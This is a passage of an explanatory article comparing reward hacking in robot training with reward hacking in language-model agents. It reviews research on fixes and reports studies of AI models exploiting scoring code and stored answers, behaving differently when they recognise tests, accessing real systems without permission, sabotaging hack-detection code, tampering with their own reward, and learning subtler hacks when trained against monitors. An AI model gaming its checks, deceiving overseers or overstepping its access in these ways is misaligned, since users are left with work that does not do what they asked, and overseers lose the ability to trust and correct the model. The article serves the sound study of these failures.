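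In the traffic problem from Pan and colleagues' study, the reference policy scored −2,280 on the true reward. Training on the flawed reward without a penalty gave −57,380, and adding the χ² penalty gave −1,150, close to the −930 from training on the true reward. In the insulin problem, penalising only differences between the trained policy's actions and the reference policy's failed to improve on the reference. Each dose may be only slightly smaller, but the differences add up to dangerous blood sugar. Small differences also add up when a robot leans slightly further at every step, so the method compares situations as well as actions.

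None of the tests involved a robot. The published scores also use the best of several penalty strengths, selected using the true reward, which a designer normally lacks. A roboticist could use an older, trusted walking controller as the reference, but if that controller neither jumped nor used an exploit, the penalty would discourage both equally.

### Screening each new experience

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes an algorithm that tries to reject an exploit before the policy learns from it. The algorithm first uses experience that contains no hacking to train two networks, one that predicts reward and another that estimates future reward. When a new step brings an unexpected reward, the algorithm makes two temporary copies of the learner and trains one with the step and the other without it.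 It then uses the existing networks to score both resulting policies, and discards the step if including it lowers the score.

Researchers added false rewards to three simulated MuJoCo robots. Half-Cheetah, for example, received a bonus for a sensor failure that occurred when it ran fast with its front end low. Policies trained the ordinary way learned to collect the bonuses. Those trained with the new method ignored them and did about as well at the intended task as a policy trained on the true reward. The method also worked in four small grid worlds.

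Random movements rarely triggered the bonus, so the robots' experience from them was clean enough to use as starting data. With thousands of robots, the starting data are less likely to be clean, because even a rare glitch would soon appear in them. The method also does little to fix a gap that exists from the start. If the starting data include knee-dragging without a penalty, the reward network learns to expect no penalty, and later drags match its predictions.

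The screening also takes a lot of computation. Each check requires 2l network updates, where l is the number of updates each copy trains ahead, plus simulated trials of both policies. If one step in 1,000 is a surprise and l is 100 (both invented figures), screening a batch of 98,304 steps takes about 19,600 updates. PPO made 30 per batch in the Solo-12 experiments. The method also needs an algorithm that stores old experience, which PPO discards, so most current walking setups couldn't use the method without major changes.

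### Correcting the simulator with real data

ASAP uses recordings from the real robot to make the simulator's mistakes visible during training. The team first trains a policy in simulation, runs it on the robot and records what happens. Replaying the same actions in simulation gives a different motion. A second policy, the delta action model, learns to adjust the actions so that the simulated robot follows the recording:

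next state = simulator(s, a + Δ(s, a)).

The original policy then trains further in this corrected simulator and runs on the real robot without the correction. Gao and colleagues give the example of a simulator that overestimates motor strength, so that the simulated robot can jump when the real one can't. The correction learns to weaken the simulated legs. A jump that needs more strength than the real motors have then fails in simulation too, and stops earning reward.

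The ASAP team first tested its learned correction using other simulators in place of the real world. When they replayed one second of motion from Isaac Sim in Isaac Gym, the average position error was 80.8 mm without correction, 77.6 mm after fitting physical parameters such as mass, and 37.9 mm with ASAP. On the real Unitree G1 humanoid, they compared ASAP only with the uncorrected policy. With ASAP, the error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a balancing move that wasn't in the correction's training data.

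Two robots broke while the team was collecting data. Correcting all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recordings, so the team corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recordings. Adjusting the actions also can't repair every error. For example, changing a gripper's commands won't stop a simulator from sticking a plate to one finger. Like Singh's learned simulators, the correction may also be wrong for movements far from the recordings, which could allow new exploits.

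### What the studies compared

| Fix | Main direct comparisons | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random torque networks | Domain randomisation and random forces | Yes |
| CaT | N-P3O and stricter versions of CaT | Yes, but only versions of CaT |
| HEPO | Heuristic reward alone, added rewards, potential-based shaping | No |
| χ² penalty | KL and action penalties | No |
| Screening new experience | Ordinary training and training on the true reward | No |
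| ASAP | Fitted parameters and a learned correction to the robot's state | Yes, but only against the uncorrected policy |

These studies don't test limits, motion priors and randomisation against each other on the same exploit. Chane-Sane and colleagues didn't compare CaT with well-tuned ordinary penalties, which it is meant to replace. Some studies also combine fixes. The CaT and ASAP policies were both trained with randomised physics, so their success on real robots can't be attributed to one fix alone.

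### Patching the reward by hand

Most teams still watch the robot, change a reward term and train again. Eureka's figure of 92 per cent for trial-and-error design comes from a survey of only 24 experts in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). The researchers also watched 30 experts work on a deliberately simple problem. A simulated creature on a small grid has to eat as often as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. The experts chose a learning algorithm and set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

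Of the experts, 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts. One expert gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being neither, and negative rewards for the two thirsty states. The best policy under this reward was to stand at the water and drink for ever. Most of the experts had rated how good each state seemed by itself, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. A similar mistake led the robot arm to hold on to its Lego brick.

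Booth and colleagues also found that a reward can suit one training setup and fail in another. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a simple algorithm performed with each. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.07 with the original. Across 107 rewards, the rankings for PPO and another algorithm, DDQN, had a correlation of −0.04. A team that switches from PPO to SAC should therefore inspect the gait again, even if the reward function hasn't changed.

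Fifteen of 22 experts had fitted their reward too closely to their own algorithm by the study's measure, but that measure has a low threshold. An expert counted if any reward they had tried earlier beat their final one by 20,000 points under any of three standard algorithms. Over 5,000 episodes, that is only four extra well-fed steps per 200-step episode. The rankings are stronger evidence, although they also come from a grid world.

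Patches can work when the designer understands the cause. Bora's humanoid crept forwards when told to stand still, because drifting at 0.2 metres per second still earned 85 per cent of the tracking reward. Bora added a penalty proportional to the drift, which still has an effect at very low speeds, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. But removing the waist penalty had created a new gap in the reward, and the seven changes aimed at the leg lift had failed even though each altered the quantity it targeted.

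Every new reward term also changes how much a policy gains by violating the others. If each patch has a 50 per cent chance of opening another exploit, a team needs two patches on average, and at 90 per cent it needs ten. Wang and colleagues rerun saved exploits after each patch, which at least stops old ones from coming back unnoticed.

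## What carries over to training language-model agents?

Companies use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and operating software. This training produces the same kinds of exploits as robot training, and some of the roboticists' checks help to find them. But agents rarely face a final test as strict as running a robot on a real floor, and a language model can read its scoring code and reason about it.

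### Software in place of the simulator

At the start of an attempt, the agent gets a written task, such as fixing a bug, and access to a sandbox, which is an isolated computer that holds the files it needs. The agent issues a command, the sandbox runs it, and the agent uses the output to choose its next command. The attempt ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on time or length. Tests then run the finished code and compare its results with the correct ones. A second language model often scores work that tests can't, such as a written report.

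| | Walking robot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Simulated robot and ground | Sandbox with files and programs |
| Actions | Joint targets, 50 times a second | Commands and edits |
| Reward | Weighted sum of terms at every step | Usually one score at the end |
| Parallel attempts | Thousands of copies of one task | Many tasks, with several attempts at each |
| Last check | The real robot | Real use, if anyone examines the result |

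The reward function for a language-model agent can also have gaps. If the tests for a coding task cover only the examples printed in the task, a program can pass by returning the expected answers for those inputs, even if it fails on all others.

The episode rules determine what counts as part of the attempt. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of findings about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a task in which a piece of code was timed. The model moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the code appeared faster without actually improving.

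Errors in the sandbox, like errors in simulated physics, let agents do things that would be impossible in real use. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. The scoring system had already computed the correct answer and left it in memory, and o3's program found and returned it. This would not work for someone who needs a new answer, because there would be no stored copy to find.

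A robotics team typically writes one reward function and runs it in thousands of environments. Each coding task needs its own tests, so a language-model training run contains hundreds or thousands of separate reward functions. If 1 per cent of 1,000 tasks have faulty tests, ten tasks reward an exploit, and all ten update the same network.

### Exploits in finished models

METR, an organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own, ran an early version of o3 on two sets of tasks. On HCAST, which covers general software work, o3 tried to exploit the scoring or the setup in 0.7 per cent of runs. On RE-Bench, which covers AI research, such attempts were more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent. o3 made them in every run of one RE-Bench task.

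The model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have drawn its attention to the flaws. But the RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and METR ran the model on them with different software, so the cause isn't certain. These scores weren't used in training, but METR treats the behaviour as evidence that similar behaviour earned reward when OpenAI trained the model.

METR looked for exploits in two ways. On RE-Bench, staff inspected runs with unusually high scores. HCAST scores can't exceed 1, so there a second language model read the records and flagged suspicious runs for people to check. When METR compared the methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, both found the same two exploits, the language model found two more, and the high scores revealed one more. If the two methods miss exploits independently, the estimated total is

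4 × 3 / 2 = 6,

so one exploit may have escaped both. Five cases are far too few for a precise estimate, but neither method was reliable alone. High scores also can't reveal exploits that fail. METR found many more once staff had read every run in three groups of tasks.

### When does hacking take over?

METR tested finished models, whereas in *SimHack*, Deng and colleagues studied how hacking spreads during training. They trained two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems that contained one of two deliberate loopholes. The scoring program either accepted tests supplied by the model or ran only the examples printed in the problem. The researchers used a fuller set of tests to determine which answers were correct.

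The models gave one answer per attempt and used no tools, so this setup is simpler than training a full agent. Deng and colleagues recorded more than 19.3 million attempts across 325 runs. They defined the onset of hacking as the first update in which at least half the attempts were hacks.

A model that hacked more often at the start sometimes took much longer to reach onset than one that hardly hacked at first but then discovered the loophole and quickly came to rely on it. The timing of onset also varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem, and it differed even between runs with identical settings.

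#### More attempts per problem

Most runs used 16 attempts per problem, but some used 32 or 64, and more attempts could make hacking start earlier. A larger group of attempts is more likely to contain a hack, just as a rare physics glitch is more likely to appear among thousands of robots. If a model hacks in 1 per cent of its attempts at a problem, the chance of at least one hack is 15 per cent with 16 attempts and 47 per cent with 64.

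But the larger groups also increased the total experience. With 16 problems per update, 64 attempts at each produce 1,024 answers, compared with 256 in the usual setting. Deng and colleagues measured the onset of hacking in updates, so at any given update the model with 64 attempts per problem had trained on four times as many answers. The result doesn't show whether larger groups make hacking take over after fewer total attempts.

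#### Why the order of problems matters

Training on easy problems first led to earlier reward hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems then come late in training, and correct answers to them are too rare to compete much with hacks.

The training algorithm, GRPO, makes this plausible, because it compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. An answer earns 0.5 points if it compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests or the loophole. Suppose all 16 answers compile, but the only one that passes is a hack. The mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.73, so the hack's advantage is

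(3.5 − 0.69) / 0.73 = 3.9.

If seven honest answers also pass, the hack's advantage falls to 1, the same as each honest answer's. The hack is therefore reinforced almost four times as strongly on a hard problem, where no honest answer passes.

#### Predicting onset without the full run

SimHack itself is a program that imitates a training run without a language model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It draws a batch of attempts from them and then updates the probabilities:

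new probabilities ∝ α(B) × old probabilities + β(B),

where B is the batch. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. The term β adds new ones, including hacking that spreads from one problem to others. Deng and colleagues fitted both to records of real runs.

After being fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, SimHack predicted the larger model's median onset of hacking under eight combinations of settings with an average error of 11.3 per cent. An estimate based on five real runs of the larger model had an average error of 23.5 per cent. Both methods had no error on one combination with a low learning rate, probably because hacking rarely took over before training ended. Without that combination, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 per cent.

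The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the larger model took about 49, so SimHack is most useful for comparing many possible setups. Deng and colleagues used it to choose four problem orders. In real training, these delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6 per cent compared with four ordinary orders, and accuracy without hacking was slightly higher. However, the loophole remained, and someone must identify a hack before SimHack can learn how it spreads.

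### Trying the robot checks on language models

#### A score that training doesn't use

Roboticists log speed errors and falls separately from the reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* does something similar for models that answer questions about images. In its main task, the model had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. A much larger model judged the answers, but its verdicts didn't affect the reward.

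Rewarding the form of the answer favoured refusals, and the reward rose while the judged quality fell. The table shows how often the judge found hacking in the smallest model (2 billion parameters).

| Reward | Hacking on clear cases | Hacking on ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer only | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| Also compares keywords with a reference answer | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Also checks keywords about the image | 27.7% | 36.7% |

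Checking the answer reduced hacking, but adding a check for keywords about the image increased it again, because the model could mention the right objects without using the image. As with rewards for walking, an extra reward term can create a new way to hack the reward. On a separate task about charts, using a language model to judge the meaning of the answer worked better than checking for keywords.

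The researchers also calculated the share of hacks among answers that earned more reward than the starting model's answers. In several settings, this share was higher than the overall hacking rate, so the higher-reward answers were disproportionately hacks. A robotics team could make the same comparison by reviewing only the clips where a new policy scores higher than the old one. However, the judge is itself a model, so its verdicts contain errors.

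#### Auditing environments before training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an audit of the environments used to train Claude models. By spring 2026, staff were creating environments faster than the review system could check them. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. The company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments and put them back into use only after repairing them.

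The flagged problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, so the share of environments with an exploitable reward was probably lower. The audit also missed some faults, in some cases because a human reviewer dismissed a correct warning from the automated monitors as a false alarm.

Anthropic suspects that repairing the training environments prevented more serious misconduct. The evidence is indirect, because the company didn't train the same model on the same mix of environments with and without the repairs.

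#### Scripted cheats and impossible tasks

METR tested its tasks on people and language-model agents before using them, partly to make them resistant to cheating, but newer models still found exploits. Robot benchmarks face the same problem when researchers switch to a stronger optimiser, because testing against known exploits can't rule out those that only the stronger optimiser would find.

Some quick scripts are still worth running. Deng and colleagues classified attempts by checking whether tests written by the model would accept a placeholder program that always returns 0, or reject a known correct solution. A team could apply both checks to its own tests before training. The placeholder corresponds to the idle robot that should fail every puzzle, and the known solution corresponds to a competent controller that should pass.

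Bora's humanoid failed to lift its leg because the pose it had to copy was impossible. Impossible software tasks can do more harm, because an agent may look for a way to get the score without solving the task. Anthropic therefore asks outside testers to confirm that every security exercise has a solution.

An impossible task can also be a useful test if the designer knows it is impossible. After its models accessed real computer systems without permission during security evaluations, Anthropic added an exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. A well-behaved agent should stop and report the problem. The company acknowledges that its earlier pre-release tests had given no warning of misconduct this serious.

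#### Varying the environment

Domain randomisation reduces the reward a policy can get from a physics exploit by varying the conditions the exploit depends on. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to agents that search for information and then answer a question. Training on the format and the final answer had rewarded agents for calling search tools, even when their reasoning didn't use the results. Some agents also came to rely on only a few tools.

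Their remedy makes the agent state whether each search result was helpful and cite the passages it used. The training program then alters that evidence and measures how the agent's judgement changes. When the program damages a passage that the agent had called helpful, the reward is

q − q′,

where q and q′ are the probabilities of calling it helpful before and after the change. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent earns 0.7. If it doesn't change, the agent earns nothing, because its judgement evidently didn't depend on the passage. Ma and colleagues combined this with other rewards and report less decorative tool use and good results on several sets of questions.

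As with randomised physics, the variation has to affect the flaw itself. Changing the file names in a coding task won't help if every version leaves the correct answer in memory.

#### Testing with the loophole removed

Sim-to-sim tests move a robot policy to a physics engine with different errors. For a language model, researchers can keep the task the same and remove only the loophole. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on a 3-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. With a loophole in the prompt, the model's training reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 updates. When tested without the loophole, its score peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the training data, and reached zero after two.

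The team used this test to evaluate a fix that resembles staying close to a trusted policy. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples and found the main directions in which its weights changed. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. The best version still scored 0.529 after two passes. The test revealed a collapse that the training reward did not show, but the study is preliminary and covers only one model and one kind of loophole.

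A test for cheating is less reliable when the model recognises it as a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), describes an experiment with two Anthropic models in an environment that offered an obvious shortcut. When a line added to the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took only a couple of days, and the author calls it tentative. If the result holds, a low cheating rate in an obvious test doesn't show how Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere.

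Anthropic found something similar in Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the model's audit transcripts, an analysis of its internal activity indicated that treating the situation as a test had influenced a choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

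A walking policy may also behave differently in a second engine, but only because its observations differ. It has no concept of a test.

#### Discarding suspect attempts

IndustReal ignores the reward from any episode in which the simulated peg and socket overlap too much. Researchers have tried the same approach with language models by filtering out suspicious attempts or penalizing them. The main difficulty is detection, because a monitor for language models often has to rely on the model's code and written reasoning, whereas IndustReal calculates the overlap from the positions of the parts.

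Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of hacks and the team discards them. The rest still earn full reward, so hacking can still spread, but more slowly. A penalty for caught hacks discourages hacking more strongly, but it also means that missed hacks earn more reward than caught ones. METR warns that training against a monitor can therefore produce subtler hacks instead of honest work, citing OpenAI experiments that found this. METR prefers to use the monitor to locate the flaw and then repair the scoring code.

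Anthropic has used a coarser version of discarding. In February 2026, it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier and changed the environments responsible. Going back removes everything the model learned in those days, good or bad, but it doesn't teach the model which attempts a monitor would catch.

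### No real floor at the end

A gait that depends on a simulator error eventually fails on a real robot. Users can sometimes catch a language-model agent's exploits in a similar way, by running the software it wrote. METR notes that the exploits it found usually produced programs that failed in obvious ways, which a user would soon notice.

Some work is never checked by a later measurement that could expose reward hacking. A report written to please a judge, for example, may look just as convincing to its reader. METR is particularly concerned about AI safety research, because its quality is harder to measure than a program's speed. Reward hacking could therefore hold back automated safety research more than automated work on making models more capable.

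The boundary between training and reality is also weaker for agents. A simulated robot can't damage anything outside its simulator, but an agent's sandbox may be connected to the internet by mistake. This happened in the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and Anthropic's preliminary view is that they may have interpreted signs of a real connection to fit this belief. They also pursued the exercise in ways that harmed real systems. A fault in the environment can therefore affect outsiders during a test, before the model is released.

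### A model that can recognise the flaw

PPO has to find a physics exploit through random movements. A language model already has extensive knowledge of software and tests, so it may identify a flaw by reading the code and try to exploit it on its first attempt. Dharna and colleagues argue that such models can make familiar failures of reinforcement learning much worse. A starting exploit rate of one in 100,000 might be reasonable for a physics glitch, but it would be far too low for o3 on RE-Bench.

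A language model can often tell that its exploit isn't what the user wanted, whereas a walking policy that drags its leg has no representation of its designer's intention. After o3 had planned to return the stored answer, METR asked it whether this followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its exploits were acceptable.

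METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, on one of the RE-Bench tasks, but o3 still planned an exploit in most runs. In a version that presented the task as scientific work with real consequences, o3 planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere between about 46 and 88 per cent, so METR could have missed a moderate effect of the instructions. People who attempted the tasks were paid for good scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

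A model may also learn to pursue approval from whatever scores it. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking and reports that several frontier models have reasoned explicitly during training about what the grader would reward. Where the grader rewards what the designer intended, such a model would behave exactly like one that had learned to do the task properly. Its behavior would differ only where the grader rewards something else, or where the model thinks it is not being scored.

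### Hacking that spreads to other misconduct

In SimHack's training runs, hacking spread from one programming problem to another. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, reported a much wider effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to exploit coding tests, either in extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were exploitable.

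As expected, the model learned to hack its reward, but it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts improved its behaviour in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

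The researchers had supplied the information about exploits, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would reach this point without help. In a 2026 follow-up with more varied faults, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 environments that had either produced hacking in a real training run or been found hackable on review. The model came to pursue high scores strongly. In simulated exercises, it tampered with its own reward function and attacked simulated computer systems to complete its tasks. The model before this training and several released Claude models all misbehaved less.

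This comparison is good evidence that rewarding hacks heavily can change a model's wider behaviour. It doesn't measure the effect of a few faulty environments among many sound ones, which is the more common situation. Anthropic also doesn't believe that faulty environments are the only cause of misconduct in its models.

Learning an exploit is not known to change a walking policy's other behaviours, as it can in language models. A policy that only sets twelve joint targets has few behaviours to change besides its other gaits. A vision-language-action model would be a better place to look for this effect, because developers often build one from a model already trained on language and images.

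One of MacDiarmid and colleagues' remedies depends on that kind of knowledge. During training, they told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. The model still exploited them almost every time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent, presumably because hacking no longer meant breaking a rule. The tests still need fixing, because the instruction doesn't change what they reward.

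According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the document that sets out how Claude should behave includes a passage with a similar message, which permits unintended strategies in faulty training environments. When Anthropic asked its models about the document, Mythos 5.1 was far more likely than any other to edit that passage. Nobody yet knows whether the permission still limits the spread of misconduct in a model that disagrees with it.
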